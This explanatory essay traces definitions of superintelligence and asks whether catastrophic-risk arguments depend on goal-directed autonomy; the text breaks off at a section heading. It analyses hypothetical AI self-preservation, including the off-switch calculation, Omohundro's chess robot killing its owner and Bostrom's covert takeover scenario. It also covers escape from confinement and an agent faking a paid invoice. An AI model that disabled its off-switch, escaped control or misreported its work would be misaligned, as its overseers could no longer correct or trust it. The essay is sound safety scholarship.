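# How superintelligence is defined, and whether catastrophic-risk arguments depend on goal-directed autonomy

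## What superintelligence, goals and autonomy mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical machine intellect far above human level across nearly all domains of interest, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. How far above, and in which domains, is disputed. Some researchers think that building one could end in human extinction, and others find that implausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for policymakers written by more than 100 independent experts, attributes the split to disagreement about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. The definition of superintelligence covers only ability, but most arguments that ASI could kill everyone also assume that the system pursues goals and acts without a person approving each step.

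Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower level on the same scale, a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. The term is also used loosely for more capable systems. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and since this definition has no upper limit, any superintelligence would also be an AGI. Real systems are more capable at some tasks than others, and a program that is superhuman only at Go is not superintelligent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that there will be a definite moment when AGI arrives, because AI already beats every person at Go and handles some 200 languages but lags behind people elsewhere. (Yoshua Bengio, who led the paper, is a pioneer of deep learning, the method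 behind current AI.)

### Catastrophe and loss of control

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish it from a catastrophic event, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves the survivors able to recover. They give the Black Death as one historical example. Under their definitions, a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be existential even if it killed few people. Other writers use "catastrophic" for both, so an argument about catastrophic risk may end in extinction or in something that people could recover from.

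Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is a route to harm rather than a harm in itself. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), neither AI research nor other safety-critical industries have a common definition, and existing definitions vary in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) has the loosest definition, in which control means setting goals and achieving them. Under that definition, individuals and groups can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and the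 potential for this has existed for a long time.

Loss of control and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. People might lose control permanently without dying out. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives a range of such outcomes, up to the complete marginalisation of humanity. The worst of them would still be existential, because they would be permanent. An existential catastrophe could also happen without any loss of control, if a person used a perfectly obedient system to design a pathogen that might kill everyone.

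Loss of control can also be active, where a system evades or resists oversight, or passive, where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control even if no system opposes them. Even a sudden failure need not involve a goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) allows that people could lose control to an unpredictable AI that pursues no goal, though it does not include that case in its survey of the evidence.

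### Intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between a machine's knowledge, its goals and its ability to act, which people easily conflate in everyday speech. They divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree.

Intelligence, in their sense, is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which includes learning, memory and reasoning. This definition doesn't specify what the knowledge is for.

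Goal-directedness is the tendency to steer towards one outcome rather than another. Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one state of its environment to another when all else is equal. For example, the rules for moving chess pieces don't favour a won position over a lost one, so a program that plays to win adds a preference. A program that learns to label photographs as accurately as the data allow has no preference among the labels, but giving one label double weight would introduce one.

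Some language models have goals and others do not. Developers first train a model to predict human-written text, which on this account gives it knowledge but no goal. Further training on instructions and human ratings typically gives it one. A little ordinary software can do the same for a model that hasn't had this further training, by including a goal in the input at every turn. The model then produces roughly what a person with that goal would have written. But Bengio and colleagues add that people have goals when they write, so a system that imitates their text may reproduce goal-seeking that nobody asked for.

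Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as sending messages, running code, spending money or moving a robot. A person with total locked-in syndrome, who cannot even blink to communicate, may be highly intelligent and have goals but has no affordances. Software's affordances are easy to misjudge. An AI confined to one computer still has some if its operators read its output and might act on it. An internet connection adds many more, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

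Their central claim is that the dangers of losing control to an AI require all three properties together, so removing any one would deal with most of those dangers. The claim rests on analysis rather than experiment, and it does not cover deliberate misuse. They acknowledge a weakness in it, which is that a person can supply the missing property. For example, a user could repeatedly ask a system without goals what to do next to reach some end, carry out the answer and report the result. Together, the user and the system would behave much like an agent. The claim still underlies the group's proposal for "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

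The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar conditions for active loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. The match is not exact, because a system can have a goal without a propensity to cause harm, as a chess program does. The danger depends on whether a system has a goal, which goal it has, and how far it will go to achieve it.

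### Autonomy

None of the three properties determines whether a system is autonomous, meaning that it acts over many steps without a person approving each one. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they grade it from 0 to 5 on a scale adapted from self-driving cars. At level 2, a person must stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time. At level 4, the system handles everything in certain circumstances, and a person oversees the rest. At level 5, there is no oversight, which they consider undesirable unless people have tightly limited what the system can do and made sure of its aims.

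An AI system's autonomy depends as much on how the system is set up as on the underlying model. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, attributes autonomy to how someone configures the system rather than to which tools are available. A company can therefore raise or lower a system's autonomy without retraining the model.

Familiar machines can have some of the four properties without the others. A thermostat is autonomous, because it runs the heating all winter without anyone approving its decisions, but no one would call it intelligent. It has a rudimentary goal, the temperature on the dial, and one affordance, the switch. A street lamp on a timer lacks even a rudimentary goal, because it comes on at six whether or not the street needs light. A crane without its driver has large affordances but none of the other three properties. A chess program pursues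 checkmate relentlessly, but it can only make moves on a board. A language model trained only to predict text has knowledge of almost every subject, but it has no goal and can act only through the people who read its output.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four real systems on a related set of scales. "Efficacy" measures how much a system can change its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are, so it is similar to affordances. "Generality" is the breadth of tasks a system can handle.

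| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the systems are now old. AlphaGo gets the same autonomy score as a language model with access to a computer, but it can affect nothing beyond a simulated board. The car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy, but all it does is drive. The goal score reflects how complex a goal a system can handle, not how firmly it pursues one, so ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo even though AlphaGo is the one that steers towards an outcome.

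### One invoice, two systems

A chatbot is a system that answers a user's messages and takes no further action by itself. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks one how to settle a supplier's invoice for 4,200 euros. It gives a sensible list of steps: compare the invoice with the order, check the bank details against earlier payments, make the transfer before the due date, and record it. Even if the advice is wrong, no money moves unless a person follows it.

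The next day the bookkeeper gives the same model access to the firm's bank account, the goal of settling the invoice, and permission to continue until it is done. The model orders the transfer, but the bank refuses it because the balance is too low. The model then moves money from the savings account and tries again. If there had been no savings, it might have paid in two parts or asked the supplier for another week. Nobody specified any of these steps. The model is now an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal.

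The model is equally intelligent on both days. Access to the account added affordances, the instruction added a goal, and the permission added autonomy. Developers have turned chatbots into agents largely by making additions like these. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw the same contrast between an AI adviser that can only recommend trades and one that can carry out transactions worth millions. Grey and Segerie distinguish a tool, which is given an instruction ("send this email"), from an agent, which is given an outcome to achieve ("increase customer satisfaction") and has to work out the steps itself.

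The bookkeeper could also have given the system access to the account but insisted on approving every transfer. The system would then have a goal and the means to pursue it, but very little autonomy. How much protection this gives depends on whether she reads what she approves, because approving everything without looking gives the system autonomy in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

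A system can also pursue the wrong goal. If the agent is told to make sure that the invoice shows as settled, the quickest way to comply is to mark it as paid in the firm's ledger and send nothing, which follows the instruction's wording but defeats its purpose. This mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend is called misalignment. The same misreading would have led the chatbot to write a poor paragraph of advice, but the agent leaves the firm with false accounts and an unpaid supplier.

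None of this requires a system to be conscious or malicious. Grey and Segerie define agency by observable behaviour. For example, a chess program reliably moves towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, and we need not suppose that it wants to win. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that their catastrophic scenarios come from systems trying to achieve their goals, not from hatred of people. Some philosophers hold that real agency requires beliefs and desires, and on their view the invoice system may not be an agent at all. This dispute is about the word "agent", since the system moves money out of the savings account whether or not we call it one.

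The plain definition of superintelligence mentions neither goals nor autonomy, so a system that only answered questions, but did so better than any expert, might seem to satisfy it. But people also excel at running companies and winning negotiations, and it is hard to see how a system could surpass them there without acting. Sources also differ on which properties make a system dangerous. Bengio and colleagues name intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, while Keep The Future Human, a campaign site, warns against combining intelligence, generality and autonomy. Neither list easily covers passive loss of control or an obedient system that designs a pathogen. We therefore need to ask whether the definition of superintelligence includes goal-directed autonomy, and whether the arguments that superintelligence could cause human extinction depend on it.

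## 1965 to 2007: the first definitions of superhuman machine intelligence

The first writers to define superhuman machine intelligence compared a machine's abilities with a person's and left its goals out. Goals became part of the definition in 2007, when the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve them.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

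People predicted that machines would overtake humans before anyone defined how far ahead the machines would be. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human powers and at some stage take control.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with individuals, so the machine has to outperform the best mathematician at mathematics and the best lawyer at law, but it need not outperform a university or a company.

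Good used this definition to argue that there would be an "intelligence explosion." Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be far better at it than any person. Since people managed to design that machine, it should be able to design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought this would "unquestionably" happen, but there are at least two reasons to doubt it. Teams design complicated machines, and a machine that surpasses every individual engineer may not surpass the whole industry that employs them. Each improvement might also be harder to find than the last, so progress could slow even as the designers got better.

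The definition describes what a machine can do and doesn't mention goals, so an idle machine could satisfy it. The explosion also requires somebody or something to start the design work. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition later writers have often repeated. People would get their method of control from the machine itself, which helps only if they can trust its answer.

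Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined such machines as "futuristic oracles" that would give political and economic advice. Ideally there would be only one, controlled by the United Nations. He said the oracles would need to be properly motivated. To the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain can't have motives, he replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. He also imagined the oracles doing more than giving advice. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, which he called a possible route to world government.

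Good was mostly optimistic. He opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though he acknowledged that people might become redundant. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had not followed the idea he proposed to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity. He first wrote about it in print in a 1983 magazine column, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and returned to it at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. The essay refers to entities with "greater than human intelligence", without specifying which humans or how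 much greater.

He listed four ways such an entity might come about. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Connections between people and computers might become so close that we could reasonably call the users superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. People form part of the superhuman intellect in three of the four cases, so its goals would presumably be partly theirs.

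Vinge also distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which think like a person but faster, from strongly superhuman ones, which are better in some deeper way that he found hard to describe. He doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years.

Vinge argued that confinement would fail even against the weak kind. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine that they could not leave their house, had only limited contact with their captors, and thought a million times faster than the captors did. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the captors. Vinge thought that over years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally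 lead to freedom.

The prisoner in this story is a person, who naturally wants to get out. The phrase "greater than human intelligence" doesn't imply that a machine would want the same, and Vinge did not argue separately that it would. His argument against rules doesn't depend on that wish. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, so competition between builders would favour the dangerous versions. He considered human extinction one possible outcome. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

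### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison with humans more exact. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. As in Good's definition, the machine has to outperform the best individuals, but "practically" allows it to fall short in a few fields.

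Bostrom explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are much worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Under his definition, a machine can also count as superintelligent without outperforming the scientific community.

He also mentioned "weak superintelligence", meaning roughly human abilities at much greater speed. This fits awkwardly with his main definition. A very fast copy of an average person would finish every task sooner, but it might still lack the wisdom of the wisest people.

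Bostrom left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. His definition doesn't mention goals or action, although the social skills it includes come close to requiring action. Goals come up only near the end of the paper, where he asks whether people would choose to build a superintelligence. He called it contentious whether programmers could arrange its motivations to guarantee that it would obey people or at least not harm them. He therefore treated a superintelligence's motives as a separate question from its abilities, and he discussed motives at length in his 2014 book.

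### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) dropped the comparison with people. They observed that an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. That would be a poor scale for machines, which might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude and whose typical performance keeps changing. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and identified a common core, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

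In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent should notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or task fits this form. An agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward there. They allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

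There are infinitely many computable environments, meaning those that a computer program can describe, so the scores cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more. They define an environment's complexity, K, as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. By this standard a string of a trillion zeros is simple, because a very short program can print it, but a long random string is complex. Each environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K, so every extra bit halves it. The whole measure, which they write with the Greek letter upsilon, is:

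Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and the sum runs over all the computable environments that Legg and Hutter allow.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better on this measure, because simple environments count for more.

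Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Suppose also that a specialist scores very well in the simplest and badly in the other two, while a generalist scores fairly well in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's score | Weighted | Generalist's score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
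| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.7 | 0.0875 |
| Total | 0.875 | | 0.525 | | 0.6125 |

The generalist scores higher than the specialist, whose total would rise only to 0.575 even with a perfect score in the simplest environment. If the specialist's one strength were in the most complex environment instead, its total would fall to 0.2625. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is in roughly that position. Legg and Hutter expect it to score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

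In the toy case, the simplest environment carries 57 per cent of the weight. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the full measure also gives very high weight to the simplest problems. It also reports the criticism that complexity is not the same as difficulty. Legg and Hutter had already accepted that a very complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They still weight by complexity because they want the measure to favour agents that reason by Occam's razor.

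### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises this measure is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, weighted as in the measure. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that best predicted the observation. It then considers every possible course of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. In the toy case, it would begin with odds of 4 to 2 to 1 on the three environments. If the first observation ruled out the simplest, the odds on the other two would be 2 to 1, and AIXI would choose the action with the highest average reward at those odds.

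Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing which shorter candidates never finish running. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the problem to this question, known as the halting problem, which no general method can answer. Even if K were available, the calculation would be too large to carry out. The measure has the same defect. Legg and Joel Veness conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that it is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and proposed an approximation. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition need not also serve as a test. Mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, for example, although no test can confirm that a sequence satisfies it.

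A bigger problem for defining superintelligence is that the scale doesn't specify where superhuman intelligence begins. Legg and Hutter present AIXI as "a super intelligent agent", but they do not know how a person would score. They wonder whether people would do much better than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses. Google DeepMind was nevertheless still using the measure in 2026.

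### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. They expected this number to be small for any reasonable machine.

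But a difference of a few bits in complexity can reverse a ranking. If the three toy environments have complexities of 1, 5 and 6 on another reference machine, the specialist now scores about 0.459 and the generalist about 0.383, though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem can be arbitrarily severe. Hutter had helped invent the measure they were criticizing. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. In that environment, everything proceeds as usual while the agent does nothing, but if it ever does anything else, it never gets any reward again. On a suitable machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI designed for such a machine would also do nothing, unless it expected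 almost no reward from doing so. It would never learn that other actions don't actually end its rewards, because it would never try them. Measured on an ordinary machine, this AIXI could score close to the minimum.

Programs that only predict don't have this problem. An agent learns only about the actions it takes, but a predictor receives the right answer whatever it guessed, so changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes.

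Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter call their own examples unnatural. But it is hard to define what makes a machine natural. According to Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested a rule such as choosing the machine with the fewest internal states. Another proposal is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some standard one. Jan Leike objects in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

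The rule might not exclude the bad machines anyway. In Leike and Hutter's construction, ten extra bits are enough to run an ordinary machine's programs on one that punishes every departure from a chosen policy, provided that policy is expected to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple, and doing nothing is a very simple policy. The defenders therefore have a plausible answer to the extreme examples but no agreed way to pick the machine, and every score depends on that choice. Bostrom's "practically every field" raises a similar difficulty, since someone has to decide which fields count and how much.

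### Where the goals come from

Legg and Hutter's definition applies to agents. They allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, but they set this case aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. The definition still covers systems that only give answers, because in their framework an answer is an action. For example, a program that only predicts the next digit of a sequence can earn a reward for each correct digit.

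A high overall score requires planning as well as prediction. In another of their examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times as much as resting would. An agent that considers only its next reward will never climb.

An agent's plans depend on the environment, which determines what earns a reward. In an environment that gives the full reward whatever happens, an agent that does nothing scores the same as one that rearranges everything within reach. The measure therefore can't detect aims that a system would pursue when its actions didn't affect the reward. A high score shows that a system can achieve goals set by its environment, but not that it has goals of its own. Conversely, a very able system that pursued a fixed aim and ignored the rewards could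 score badly. AIXI does have a constant goal, to maximise reward, but we know this because Hutter wrote it into the definition.

The measure also doesn't show whether a machine acts autonomously. The agent's actions go straight to the environment, and the formula has no separate place for a person who approves them. In Legg and Hutter's framework, someone who checked every action would be part of either the agent or the environment. A machine acting alone could therefore get the same score as a machine and its supervisor working together.

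## 2008 to 2014: why goals were thought to make superintelligence dangerous

I. J. Good, Vinge and Bostrom had defined superhuman intelligence without working out in detail what a superintelligent machine would do. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that part of its behaviour is predictable even if nobody knows its goal, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer interruptions. Bostrom later built this argument into a case for existential risk.

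### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still be harmful. He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's usual example was a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It can't win if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to keep people away from the plug. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the owner, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. It also has reasons to rob banks, since money would pay for chess books and tutors, and to break into other computers, which could run its algorithms. He sorted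 the drives into four groups: protecting itself, acquiring resources, using them efficiently and improving its own design. He thought a robot with all of these drives would behave like a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess.

The full argument starts from self-improvement. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. His argument therefore assumes from the outset that the system is goal-directed and can act in the world. A better algorithm would help such a system at every later step, but a botched change that altered its goal would do harm for just as long. The system therefore has a reason to study its own design, state its goal explicitly and protect that goal from change.

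Omohundro expected the system to express its goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. He relied on a theorem from economics, which says that an agent can lose resources for nothing unless it acts as if it maximises its expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving around the three cities, paying for petrol without ending up better off. Evolution and markets remove such inconsistencies only when a competitor exploits them, but a machine that can redesign itself could look for them in advance.

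He doubted that barriers would prevent any of this. If programmers locked the system out of its own code, it would treat the lock as another problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it might build a second program and improve that instead. He recommended building human values into the goal and backing them with laws.

Ordinary chess programs do none of these things, and Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that they never could, because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves its programmers defined. Guarding the plug is not a chess move, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to consider it. This objection is correct for programs like Deep Blue, but not for Omohundro's robot, which has a model of the world that includes plugs, owners and banks. The drives Omohundro describes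 therefore require a goal, knowledge of the world beyond the task, and actions that can affect that world.

*AI prediction case study 5* separates the weak claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives from the strong claim that it very likely would. It credits Omohundro with strong evidence for the weak claim. The strong claim also depends on whether the systems people build resemble his utility maximisers.

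### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for two theses, one about which goals a machine could have and one about what it would do to achieve them.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate digits of pi forever or make as many paperclips as possible. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

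Bostrom used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that counting sand is pointless. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if every fully rational being would recognise and obey certain moral facts, a machine could lack that part of rationality and still plan better than any person.

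Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives a simpler example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). Making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. He also answers the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agrees that it might understand them, but argues that it would have no reason to avoid them if its goal left them out.

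The orthogonality thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom added that it is probably easier to build a machine that values only calculating digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This was plausible when programmers expected to write goals by hand. It is less obvious for systems that learn from human writing, although a system can know what people value without pursuing it.

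The thesis is also about agents. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. A very intelligent system with no goal would not appear on the graph, so the thesis doesn't settle whether one could exist.

Bostrom suggested that we might be able to predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour even if it could have almost any goal. We might know which goal its designers gave it, or a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Even without knowing either, we can ask which instrumental goals would help it achieve almost any final goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, a wide range of final goals favour the same instrumental goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He named five such instrumental goals and discussed exceptions to each.

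| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal could do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with a different goal would stop working towards the present one | Adopting a new goal would win other agents' trust |
| Greater intelligence | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Reliable advice is available, or the improvement costs too much |
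| Better technology | The same inputs produce more | Developing it costs more than it is worth |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any goal | The agent cannot use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

The sea squirt illustrates the exception for intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, and we wouldn't say they have a drive to do so.

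Bostrom's most extreme predictions concern resources. He argued that even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, would keep acquiring resources to check again that there really were 32, if doing so had no downside and it had nothing better to do. It would do this even though each check added less than the one before. He thought resources could become very easy to obtain for a superintelligence without rivals, since a single self-copying space probe could eventually give it access to much of the universe. He conceded that the reasoning is less clear when other agents have similar power.

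An agent calculating pi might therefore have a reason to eliminate people, who could interfere with it and whose bodies contain matter it could use. It might cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits, then destroy them once it expected that to produce more. This makes good behaviour from a weak system poor evidence of how it would behave with more power.

### The 2014 definition and the argument for catastrophe

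Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". He distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do a year's thinking in under an hour. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. Including the collective form makes this definition broader than his 1998 one, which excluded companies.

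None of these definitions mentions a goal. Goals come in with the argument for catastrophe, which extends over several chapters. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, gives its conclusion as the claim that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The argument also uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and control the world. It can be set out as seven premises:

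| | Premise | Requires a goal? | Requires independent action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can build a machine far above human level in virtually all domains | No | No |
| 2 | The first one improves so fast that no rival catches up | No | Only if it improves itself |
| 3 | It pursues a final goal that extends into the future | Yes | No |
| 4 | That goal leaves out much of what people value | Yes | No |
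| 5 | More resources and less human interference would help to achieve the goal | Yes | No |
| 6 | Its abilities give it a decisive strategic advantage | No | Yes, unless people control how it uses them |
| 7 | It uses this advantage to take resources that people need to survive | Yes | Yes |

The definition of superintelligence appears only in premise 1. Premises 3, 4, 5 and 7 all require the machine to have a goal. Without them, the argument describes a machine with enormous abilities but no reason of its own to use them against anyone. A person might still use the machine to harm people, but that risk would need a separate argument.

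Premise 6 in Betz's reconstruction also assumes that the machine has the physical as well as the cognitive means to take control of any resources on Earth. Bostrom tried to show how it could acquire the physical means through skills such as persuasion, hacking and technological research. In his takeover scenario, the machine prepares in secret while people can still stop it. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, it then acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. A superintelligence that could only answer questions would have to persuade someone to do much of this for it. Bostrom discussed such restricted systems, which he called oracles and tools, later in the book.

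### The off-switch calculation

Suppose a system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it achieves anything. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects:

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

It could instead spend 5 units' worth of effort on disabling the switch, after which nobody could stop it:

100 − 5 = 95

Disabling the switch is therefore worth 25 units to the system, even if it places no value on its own survival. In general, the system gains by disabling the switch whenever the chance of shutdown, multiplied by what it would lose in a shutdown, is greater than what it gives up to disable the switch. In this example, that means any chance above 5 per cent. At 3 per cent, the system would leave the switch alone, because that yields 97 units and disabling it yields 95.

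The arithmetic is the same if there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will replace the system's goal, because work towards the new goal would count for nothing by the standard of the old one. The calculation applies to a system that picks whichever plan best serves its goal, and it rests on three further assumptions:

- The system cares about later outcomes. One that cared only about the answer it was giving now would lose nothing if someone switched it off afterwards.
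- It can act on the switch, directly or through someone else, and knows that it can.
- Nothing in its goal counts against disabling the switch. If the goal deducted 50 units for doing so, disabling it would yield only 45.

### The objection from evolution

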